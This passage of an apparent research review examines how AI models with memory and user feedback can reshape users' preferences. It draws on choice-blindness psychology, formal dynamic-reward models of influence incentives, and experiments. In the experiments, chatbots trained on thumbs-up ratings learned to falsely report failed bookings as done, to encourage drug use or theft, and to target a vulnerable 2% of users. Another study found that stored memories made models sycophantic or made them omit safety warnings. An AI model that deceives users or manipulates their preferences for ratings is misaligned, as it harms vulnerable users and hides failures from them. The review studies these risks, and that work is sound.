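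Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied behavioural targeting, in which a company picks an ad based on what someone has done online. They argue that people who know an ad was chosen this way read it as a label for themselves. Someone shown an ad for a "green" product, for example, would infer that the advertiser has concluded from their browsing that they care about the environment. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers compare this to a classic finding that people who are called charitable after donating are more likely to donate again.

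Across four studies, Summers and colleagues found that people adjusted their view of themselves to fit an ad targeted at them, and that this affected what they intended to buy and some related behaviour. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* describes one of the experiments, in which 188 students first spent ten minutes on the internet. The ad changed how people saw themselves only if they knew it was based on their browsing history. Ads aimed at a demographic group had no such effect.

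The effect appeared only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate. A targeted ad is therefore unlikely to turn a committed meat eater into a vegetarian, but it might turn a passing interest into part of how somebody sees themselves. The second possibility may be the more relevant worry for an assistant with memory, because its stored notes about a user usually start from something the user did. Someone who once asked how to recycle a yoghurt pot could find the assistant treating them as an environmentalist, and the label would be plausible enough for them to accept it.

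### Choices people didn't make

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden developed a harsher test, in which the experimenter misleads people about what they have just chosen. They call people's failure to notice the switch choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people, most of them students, 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card, a technique borrowed from card magic, to hand over the face the participant had rejected. The participant then explained why they had preferred it. People caught about a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed strange.

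Everyone then chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. In the six pairs where people had to explain their choice, they picked their original face again 93% of the time if the experimenter had left the pair alone and 57% of the time if the experimenter had swapped it. For swaps that people hadn't noticed, the figure was 44%, so they more often picked the face they had originally rejected. Finally, people rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. The face they had first chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the rejected one in ordinary pairs and 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs, mainly because ratings of the rejected faces had risen.

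Because the swapped pairs were chosen at random, the result avoids the artefact that Izuma and Murayama described, in which a choice merely reveals an existing preference. The effect on the final ratings was 0.73 standard deviations, well above the 0.40 in the pooled studies by Enisman and colleagues. But the calculation treats 240 choices by 40 people as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

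People may also have warmed to the rejected face because they looked at it for longer. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half went through the swaps and were consistent for 83% of ordinary pairs and 62% of swapped ones. The researchers openly gave the other half one face from each pair to look at for ten seconds. This group was consistent 88% of the time after looking at the face they had chosen and 78% after looking at the one they had rejected, a difference that could be due to chance. Johansson and colleagues conclude that looking time can't be the mechanism, but each figure is based on only 60 choices, so it could still account for part of the effect.

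People can miss switches in food and drink as well as in photographs. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, and the experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers sampled the rejected product again, explained why they liked it best, and noticed no more than a third of the switches.

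### Whether people noticed

Some people who appeared to fall for these tricks were probably being polite. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92% when it included swaps they identified after the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong. Of the ten people who said nothing during the choices, nine later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

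A further experiment with 23 people used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original materials. In it, 26% of the swaps went unreported both times. Both experiments used more swaps per person than the Lund studies, which makes the trick easier to spot.

Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the photograph experiment, pupils widened at swapped pictures even when people didn't object. Johansson and colleagues cite a study from their own group that found no widening for unreported swaps. The two groups' results therefore differ on pupil widening as well as on what people say.

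Politeness can explain why someone defends a photograph they didn't pick, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they later choose that face or rate it higher on its own. Indifference could explain some later switches, but people who didn't care which face they chose would have been far less than 93% consistent in the ordinary pairs. The new results therefore weaken the claim that people are blind to their own choices more than the claim that their preferences change.

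### Whether the change lasts

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment with 32 people in Singapore. When people had only made a choice, they rated the chosen faces 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected ones that day. Explaining the choice widened the gap to 0.91, while explaining a face that had been swapped for the chosen one narrowed it to 0.38. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about 16 days later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. The sample is small, but there is no sign of a lasting change.

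The change lasted longer for political opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran one experiment with 140 people and repeated it with 232. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with statements about issues such as who should run Swedish schools. The software then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter went over those two answers and two unaltered ones with each participant. People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own.

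A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper questionnaire that repeated the statements. Across all the altered answers, including those people had corrected, opinions had shifted towards the false answer by about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale, relative to untouched answers. A week later the shift was about 5 points in the original experiment and 7 in the repeat. Among the altered answers that people had accepted, 41% in the original experiment and 47% in the repeat were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's first answer after a week, compared with 12% and 17% of the untouched ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to opinions they had held with less confidence, and such opinions may change anyway.

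The shift weakened within a week, which suggests that the longer delay explains some of the difference from the Singapore result. But a shift that is still present after a week, on a new questionnaire, is hard to explain as politeness towards an experimenter. Of the experiments that gave people false information about their own views, this one provides the best evidence of a changed attitude, although it measured only what people said, not how they voted or acted.

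Half of Strandberg's participants only read out their supposed position, while the other half also gave reasons for it. Among accepted answers, giving reasons added about 10 points to the immediate shift, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 16 in the combined data. Talking for longer made no clear difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a similar result from a large replication of a related experiment. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral one, and having a choice about writing it made no difference. Producing arguments for a position may therefore matter more than believing that one chose it.

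The risky case for an assistant would be guessing wrongly what a user feels and then asking, in a friendly way, why they feel that way. A user with a firm view would probably object, but one without a firm view might supply a reason, which the assistant could then store as confirmation of its guess.

Telling people about the mistake afterwards may not fully undo its effect. In an experiment from *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people made blind choices between faces they had rated equally and then learned that their choices had been random. They still rated the "chosen" faces higher than before, while their ratings of the other faces didn't change significantly. The effect was small and measured soon after the choice, but it suggests that deleting a false line from an assistant's memory may not restore the user's earlier taste.

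## Formal models of a learner that can change what it learns

The experiments on films, faces and political opinions tested whether people's preferences moved. In a formal model, the modeller assumes that preferences move and works out what a learning system does as a result. The model can simulate thousands of rounds of interaction between a user and a system, but the simulated user reacts exactly as the modeller has specified. Formal models can therefore show what would follow from a given kind of influence, but not how much influence real assistants have.

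### A decision process in which preferences move

Engineers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a single fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace that single function with a family of functions, and let the system's actions affect which one describes the user next. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

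- S is the set of possible states of the world, and s_t is the state at step t.
- Θ (theta) is the set of the user's possible "cognitive states", and θ_t is the one at step t. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the user judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- 𝒜 is the set of actions open to the system, and a_t is the action at step t.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that the world and the user move to a particular new pair of states, given the current pair and the action.
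- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

A policy, π, is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the system adds up the scores. For the user with the stored line "prefers short answers", s would be the question, a the length of the answer, and θ how much the user likes each length. T would include any effect of short answers on the user's taste.

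An ordinary Markov decision process could also include the user's preferences in its state, but Carroll and colleagues point out that engineers would still have to choose which version of those preferences to use when scoring each step. Writing θ separately makes this choice easy to see, because R_θ can score today's answer by what the user wants today, wanted last year or will want ten conversations from now.

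In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores being left alone at 10 points a round and conspiracy content at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, who scores further content at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three rounds, showing him the content totals 100 points and leaving him alone totals 30, so a system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives each round will convert him. If it planned over only two rounds, it would leave him alone, because that totals 20 and converting him totals 0.

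### Ten rounds of A or C

The same thing can happen with a much milder change in taste than Bob's. Suppose a user scores option A at 0.6 every time and option C at only 0.2 at first, but each serving of C raises its score by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.0. Over five rounds, A totals 3.0 and C totals 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.0. At nine rounds they tie at 5.4, and over ten rounds C wins by 6.4 to 6.0. Mixing the options doesn't help, as nine rounds of C and one of A total only 6.0. A system that plans five rounds ahead will therefore keep serving A, while one that plans ten rounds ahead will serve C, accepting several low scores to change the user's taste.

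Whether the change was worth making depends on when we ask the user. By the user's initial preferences, ten rounds of C are worth 2.0 and ten rounds of A are worth 6.0. By the final preferences, C is worth 10.0 and A is still worth 6.0. The total of 6.4 matches neither valuation because it adds scores given as the user's preferences changed, treating a point as equivalent in every round. If the user had only become a more generous rater, the 0.4-point advantage would not show that C had served them better.

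Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system that maximizes a user's total score keeps doing something the user never wants. In one frame of mind, the user gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it takes a certain action. In another, the user gives 25 points when it does nothing and 20 when it acts. The action puts the user in the second frame of mind, and doing nothing returns the user to the first. The user always prefers that the system do nothing, but after the first round, acting every time earns 20 points a round, while doing nothing every time earns 5.

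They also prove a general result for users who can have only two sets of preferences and can't change back. If the system's best long-run average score without the change is lower than the average it could earn afterward, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. The A and C example has more than two sets of preferences, but the same reasoning applies, with long-run averages of 0.6 without the change and 1.0 after it.

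A short horizon isn't a complete fix, because a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait even though it erodes trust later. One that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons. Planning ahead gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from that influence, but it also lets the system account for harm that shows up in later scores.

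### Whose preferences a training method counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences are used to score each step. They match several to existing training methods, but only loosely, because most of those methods don't explicitly account for changing preferences. The last column of the table applies each objective to ten rounds of A or C, assuming that the user's tastes would stay the same without the system and that serving A doesn't change them.

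| Objective | Preferences that score each answer | Similar methods | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment | Recommenders that maximize clicks over a long period | C |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Training on judgements people make after reading an answer | C |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training on it over long conversations | A |
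| Myopic reward | The user's at that moment, ignoring later answers | Recommenders that maximize the next click | A |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Some research proposals | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that moment, with a ban on changing them | None; Carroll and colleagues propose it | A |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Attempts to correct for people's biases | Depends on the designer |
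| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the user could come to have | None; Carroll and colleagues propose it | Depends on what counts as inaction |

Final reward gives a system the most room to change people. It favours C at five rounds, because five servings leave the user's liking at 0.7, and 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 is more than A's 3.0. Real-time reward doesn't favour C until the tenth round. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, where raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

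Initial reward gives the system nothing to gain if a user later comes to like something else, which makes it look safer, but it can still produce *lock-in*, where the system's estimate of what a user wanted in the past overrides what the user now asks for. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user named Charlie wants while he still approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. Further training rewards the chatbot for satisfying those early preferences, so it encourages the habits even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

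A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences may work to stop those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking video game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but who comes to like onions more by handling them. A robot that scores the game by the player's initial tastes has a reason to keep the player away from onions, even when delivering one would help the team. The game requires onions three times as often as plates, so a robot that follows the player's current tastes has a reason to make the player like onions. It can do this by blocking the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions.

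Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences stay the same, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now hates it.

### Why the cautious rule tends to recommend doing nothing

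The last objective in the table tries to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every set of preferences the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that a user in cognitive state θ expects to give the policy, and π_noop for the policy of always doing nothing. The condition is then

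EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Any policy that passes is acceptable under the objective if it can't be made better by one set of preferences without being made worse by another. This allows some influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook, as a teacher and as someone still undecided would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career.

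That much agreement is probably unusual. Under this rule, every possible self has a veto, and a large gain for one can't make up for a small loss for another. Bob's original self thinks doing nothing is the best available policy, so any exposure to conspiracy theories fails the test, however much his later self would enjoy it. Selves that would exist only if the system created them also have a veto. A more persuasive assistant can create more of these selves, so it faces more vetoes and may have fewer permitted actions.

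The result also depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means that the user gets no answers and gives no points, ten rounds of C pass the test, because they score 2.0 even under the user's initial preferences. A also passes, so the rule allows either. But if inaction means continuing to serve A, as the user already expects, C fails because it scores four points lower than A under the initial preferences. For an assistant, inaction could mean not answering, answering without personalization or keeping last month's settings, and each could permit different behaviour.

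### Influence without an incentive

In the examples so far, the system usually scores better on its objective by changing what the user wants, which gives it an *incentive to influence*. A system can also change people without such an incentive.

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical tastes and initially score both short and long answers at 0.5. Their assistant starts with correct estimates of these scores, updates the relevant one after every score, and serves the length with the higher estimate. If the estimates are equal, it serves the default, which a coin toss sets to short for Ana and long for Ben. Each user scores every answer they get, and their liking for that length then rises by 0.1, up to 1.0.

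In the first round Ana rates the short answer 0.5, so the figures are still equal and the default stays. She rates it 0.6 in the second round and 1.0 by the sixth. The figure for long answers is still 0.5 because she never sees one. Ben's record is the reverse. The assistant now reports that Ana prefers short answers and Ben prefers long ones, each by half a point. It is right about both, but their preferences differ only because of a coin toss.

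This assistant had no incentive to change Ana's taste, because its objective covered only the next answer, and each answer it served affected only the scores of later ones. A designer who checked that objective would find no incentive to manipulate her.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a more realistic version of this loop. Their recommender is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the feedback on each item it shows. It is designed for a user whose taste is fixed, but in their model every recommendation pulls the user's taste slightly towards the item shown. If the algorithm mostly shows the item it currently estimates the user will like best, the user's taste can settle at one of several end points, depending partly on their early tastes. The algorithm's estimate eventually settles in the same place, so its accuracy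 doesn't show that the user had that taste to begin with.

In this model, serving items at random would make every user's tastes drift towards the average of the catalogue, whatever they liked at first. Users would end up with the same tastes instead of keeping their original ones.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" more broadly. Under their definition, a policy influences a user if the user's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the user. The definition deliberately includes side effects, and it covers Ana's assistant. This broader meaning suits an engineer who wants to know whether users will change. The narrower meaning is more useful for choosing a remedy, because removing what a system gains by changing people does not prevent changes that are only side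 effects.

### Incentives that training can uncover

It can be hard to tell whether a system has an incentive to influence its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable.

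Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. Engineers often rely on incentives staying hidden, for instance by training a system only on immediate results so that it never learns the later effects of its actions. The researchers tested how reliable this is.

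In one test, a learner plays a repeated game against its own past choices. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But the learner was trained only on its immediate reward, so it should always defect, and simple learners did. Many learners cooperated, however, after the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to have cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when the selection took place, so their habits spread, even though none of them had learned to plan ahead.

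This can also happen without selection between learners. A standard algorithm called Q-learning, again trained only on immediate rewards, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it credited its current action with points that the previous one had earned.

Another experiment used a toy news service, where seeing an article made simulated readers more interested in its topic. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, it caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the effect. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions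 went to another, largely fixed the problem in the simple games but not in the news service.

A company could produce a similar selection effect without population-based training. Suppose it tries ten versions of a memory feature for a month and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up ratings. If one version happens to make its users easier to please, the company will be more likely to keep it, even if no version plans ahead or tries to influence anyone.

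Regular retraining can also make a recommender act as if it plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching during the whole session. It doesn't plan ahead, but its predictions depend on how it usually behaves later in a session. They show that if engineers repeatedly deploy it, collect data and retrain it, its behaviour approaches that of a system that does plan ahead, provided its predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions are often poor and real users change for other reasons, so actual recommenders may fall well short of this. Still, a company can't tell how far ahead its system is effectively optimizing just by checking whether it picks one answer at a time.

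### What this means for the four routes

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes personalization as targeting the system's current estimate of a user's preferences. The four routes differ in how they form that estimate and in whether anything rewards the system for changing the user.

Custom instructions involve no learning, so the assistant has no score to improve by changing the user's preferences. The instructions could still change them, though. If a user writes "keep it short" in January, the assistant will still be following that in June, and the user may have grown used to short answers by then. The main risk is lock-in, although the user can at least find the instruction and change it.

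Stored memories and inferred profiles are closer to the case of Ana and Ben, because an early guess can be self-confirming without any incentive. The company can introduce an incentive if it tunes what its software remembers to earn higher ratings or bring people back more often. That tuning may favour memories that make users easier to satisfy, even if the assistant treats each answer separately.

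Training an assistant on an individual user can produce either kind of influence. An assistant that only uses a per-user reward model to choose between drafts gains nothing from changing what the user will like next week. If engineers train it to maximize the total score over many conversations, its incentives depend on the length of the horizon and the age of the reward model. A fixed reward model favours the user's earlier preferences, as it did with Charlie. One that engineers keep updating with new ratings is closer to real-time reward, and can make it worthwhile for the assistant to move the user towards C.

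Updating the reward model can't always free a user from lock-in, though. If the assistant has already led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories, a new reward model will learn that he wants them.

### Why choices alone can't reveal a reshaped user

Cleo has always preferred short answers to long ones by half a point, and her assistant has served her well. Ana developed the same half-point preference because of her assistant's default. Under the preference-learning formula, both will now pick the short answer in about 62% of side-by-side comparisons. A million more comparisons would give the same figure for both, so they couldn't show whose preference had changed.

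Older records would help distinguish Ana from Cleo, because Ana's scores rose and Cleo's didn't. But Ana's scores may have risen because she started a busier job, or because she discovered that short answers had suited her all along. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the same difficulty in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. When an algorithm keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

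In terms of probability, let D be everything the company has recorded about Ana. If D is equally likely whether the assistant or the new job changed her taste, then

P(D | assistant) = P(D | new job),

and the record gives no reason to favour one explanation over the other. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help if the two explanations keep making the same predictions. The company needs to know what Ana would have wanted if she had started with long answers. Ben provides that information in the example, but only because he had the same tastes as Ana and a coin toss chose their defaults. Real users don't come in identical pairs, so a company would need to randomize defaults across large groups.

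Some researchers are more optimistic about working backwards from existing records. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, report recovering people's original ratings from a single snapshot of the current ones and identifying which items the system had recommended to them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give conditions under which a person's reactions to recommendations reveal their initial preferences. Both methods depend on assumptions about how recommendations affect people. These can stand in for the missing comparison, but if they are wrong, the method may produce a precise estimate of an original taste the person never had.

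A company could prove that its assistant had changed Ana's taste and still not know whether she minded. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a system also needs to learn people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what their preferences should be. For example, someone who hates mushrooms may wish they liked them.

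Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with another example that uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only these numbers must treat them the same. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which self should count, but all of them require information about the person that isn't in the numbers.

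### Whether the assumptions decide the results

The obvious objection to these models is that they produce influence because the modellers built it in. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of readers in their news service change "by construction", and that their experiment concerns how much faster those interests change under a different training method. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed that a standard Q-learning recommender can learn to change the preferences of simulated users. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find such a strategy if one exists, but Evans and Kasirzadeh had designed the users so that the strategy would work.

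Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose interest in an item grows when they click on it and shrinks when they ignore it. A recommender that knew these interests perfectly and always served the user's favourites drove the interests to extremes faster than two common learning algorithms did. Random recommendations also drove them to extremes, but slowly. This suggests that better knowledge of what users want can make their interests become extreme faster, but only if clicks strengthen interest in this way. Jiang and colleagues say we typically don't know how real users' interests change.

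In the A and C example, the result depends more on how high liking for C can rise than on how fast it rises. Cutting the effect of each serving from 0.1 to 0.05 delays the tie from 9 rounds to 17, and cutting it to 0.01 delays the tie to 81, but a system with a long enough horizon would still change the user. If liking for C levels off at 0.6, however, C doesn't beat A over any horizon.

Fading could matter just as much. Suppose each serving adds 0.1 to the user's liking for C, but half of the total gain disappears before the next serving. The user's liking for C then never gets above 0.3 when the assistant serves it, so changing the user's taste is never worthwhile. The experiments on people give some reason to expect fading, since the effects on face ratings and political opinions shrank within days or weeks. But those studies changed people's views once, and an assistant can influence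 them every day, so we can't tell from either study where someone's tastes would settle.

Other results don't depend on how people react. The tests in which short-sighted learners began to cooperate had no users, so they are evidence about training methods whatever is true of human tastes. The finding that Bob and Diana have the same numbers doesn't depend on human tastes either.

Kanwal and Tran extend the dynamic-reward model to several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. They review evidence that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. If so, Ana and Ben are a more realistic warning than the user who gradually comes to love option C. The system had to serve that user several poor answers to overcome a clear initial preference for A, whereas Ana and Ben started with no preference, and a different default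 was enough to make their preferences diverge.

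## Tests of models with memory, user feedback and simulated users

In the formal models, a modeller wrote both the system's options and the user's reactions. Researchers have also trained and tested actual language models, usually with a second model playing the user. These tests give better evidence than the formal models about what an assistant does with feedback or a stored profile. We learn much less from them about how people's preferences would change, because the user's side of the conversation is still invented.

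### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Companies have mostly trained chatbots on judgements from paid annotators. User ratings are free and contain information about individual taste, so companies have a commercial reason to train on them too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what might happen if they did. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had other models play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on those ratings, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle.

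Some simulated users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In a therapy-style setting, users described being tempted by drugs or theft and rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them to give in. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family learned it too.

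In those runs every user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding them. The background text implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour among the 2% and gave the others sensible advice. The result held even when the text didn't call anyone gullible.

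Such a small group is enough when the chatbot can tell who is in it. Suppose harmful encouragement raises ratings by g points among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers them by l points among the rest. A chatbot that treats everyone alike raises its average rating this way only if 0.02g is more than 0.98l, so g has to be over 49 times l. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the vulnerable users, which raises its average rating by 0.02g without lowering the ratings from everyone else. A stored profile could help it tell them apart. Paid annotators are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about the person rating it.

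Most of these simulated users weren't changing their minds, though. The therapy users already wanted to give in to temptation, and the chatbot learned to approve. The test closest to preference construction involved users who were unsure whether to try a harmful activity, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users then tried the harmful activity more often. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because the users enjoyed the harmful choice and could then rate later answers more highly.

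The chatbot learned manipulation in conversations of only one or two turns, so a long horizon wasn't necessary. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The results leave open whether a longer horizon makes influence more likely, as Carroll and colleagues' theory suggests.

Standard tests often missed the problem, with the trained chatbots scoring about the same as before on benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy* (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

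Tests of an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 can't reliably show how often a current assistant would behave like this. Later work on larger models has mostly looked at milder behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user's message mentioned deception or manipulation. It warns that positive ratings can lead models to affirm users even more. The same concern arose over the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

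Training for something other than approval can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested warmth, a trait that many users might choose for their assistant. Models trained to be warmer had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher on the original questions and 11.0 points higher when the user also stated a belief. A company that trained an assistant for users who like a warm tone could therefore make it less accurate for them without rewarding it for agreeing.

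### Stored profiles and agreement

An assistant with memory might become more agreeable without further training if its notes reveal what the user believes. InternetUA's *Небажані наслідки. Попередня пам’ять в ШІ може погіршувати його відповіді* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes two studies in which the AI company Writer tested this. In one, the researchers told models that the user's favourite book was *Station Eleven*, then asked them to name a popular dystopian bestseller. The models named *Station Eleven* much more often than usual, although the question had nothing to do with the user's taste. Two tools that compress memories, Mem0 and Zep, made the effect stronger.

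In the other study, the researchers gave the simulated user false ideas about finance and asked models to analyse a company. Without memory, the model correctly concluded that the business needed a lot of capital and was losing many customers. With memory, it began to agree with the user's mistaken assumptions or to draw false conclusions from their past preferences. More stored context led to worse answers. The study gives reason to expect this effect, but the news report includes no error rates from which to judge its size. Writer didn't test Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had trained specifically to resist such errors.

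By 2026, at least two benchmarks, OP-Bench and PersistBench, tested for sycophancy as a memory failure, according to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Good and bad personalization seem easy to tell apart in the finance example, since a profile can reasonably change the tone of an answer but shouldn't change its conclusion about whether a company needs capital. Style and substance are harder to separate when the user just wants less text.

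### What a short answer leaves out

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested a stored line very close to our user's "prefers short answers". The test has 100 everyday decisions on subjects such as health, money and safety. In one, the assistant's memory records that the user has an attached garage, and the user asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. Each model answered the same questions with and without the extra line "Prefers short, simple answers", and two other models checked whether the answers contained the critical information.

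The table shows how often answers lacked at least one critical item. The last column gives the share of answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off, for 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Without the stored line, that share was between 0% and 3%.

| Model | Critical item missing, no stored preference | Critical item missing, short answers preferred | Picked for the user, short answers preferred |
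|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out something critical gave no sign of the omission. Shortness alone doesn't explain the omissions, because Gemini once kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer. Asking for short answers doesn't mean accepting this loss, because people can't weigh the loss of a warning they don't know exists, and they probably had other questions in mind when they expressed the preference.

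The insurance questions matter more for preference construction because someone who has never thought about life insurance may have no view on which kind they want. An answer that names one kind and leaves out the trade-off gives them little basis for forming a preference.

Cahyono also tested memories that the models wrote themselves. In an unrelated chat, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Most models almost always recorded this as a general trait. Four of the five models then left critical items out of later answers more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But part of the increase came from having any earlier chat at all. The effect was clear only for DeepSeek when compared with an earlier chat that lacked the remark.

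Cahyono chose scenarios in which an omission could do harm, so the percentages don't show how often such omissions happen in ordinary use. The two judging models also disagreed on 18% of the critical items, although Cahyono counted an omission only if both found it. The comparison within each model is more reliable because only the stored line changed.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

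A stored preference can be accurate but irrelevant to the question. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. They tested four models on whether a preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. People correctly identified preferences that should play no part 86% of the time, compared with between 6% and 38% for the models, even though the models were instructed to judge whether each memory applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences in memory, people correctly dismissed all of them 75% of the time, while GPT-5 almost never did.

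Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results only weakly support this. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1 at 28% and DeepSeek-V3 at 38%, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

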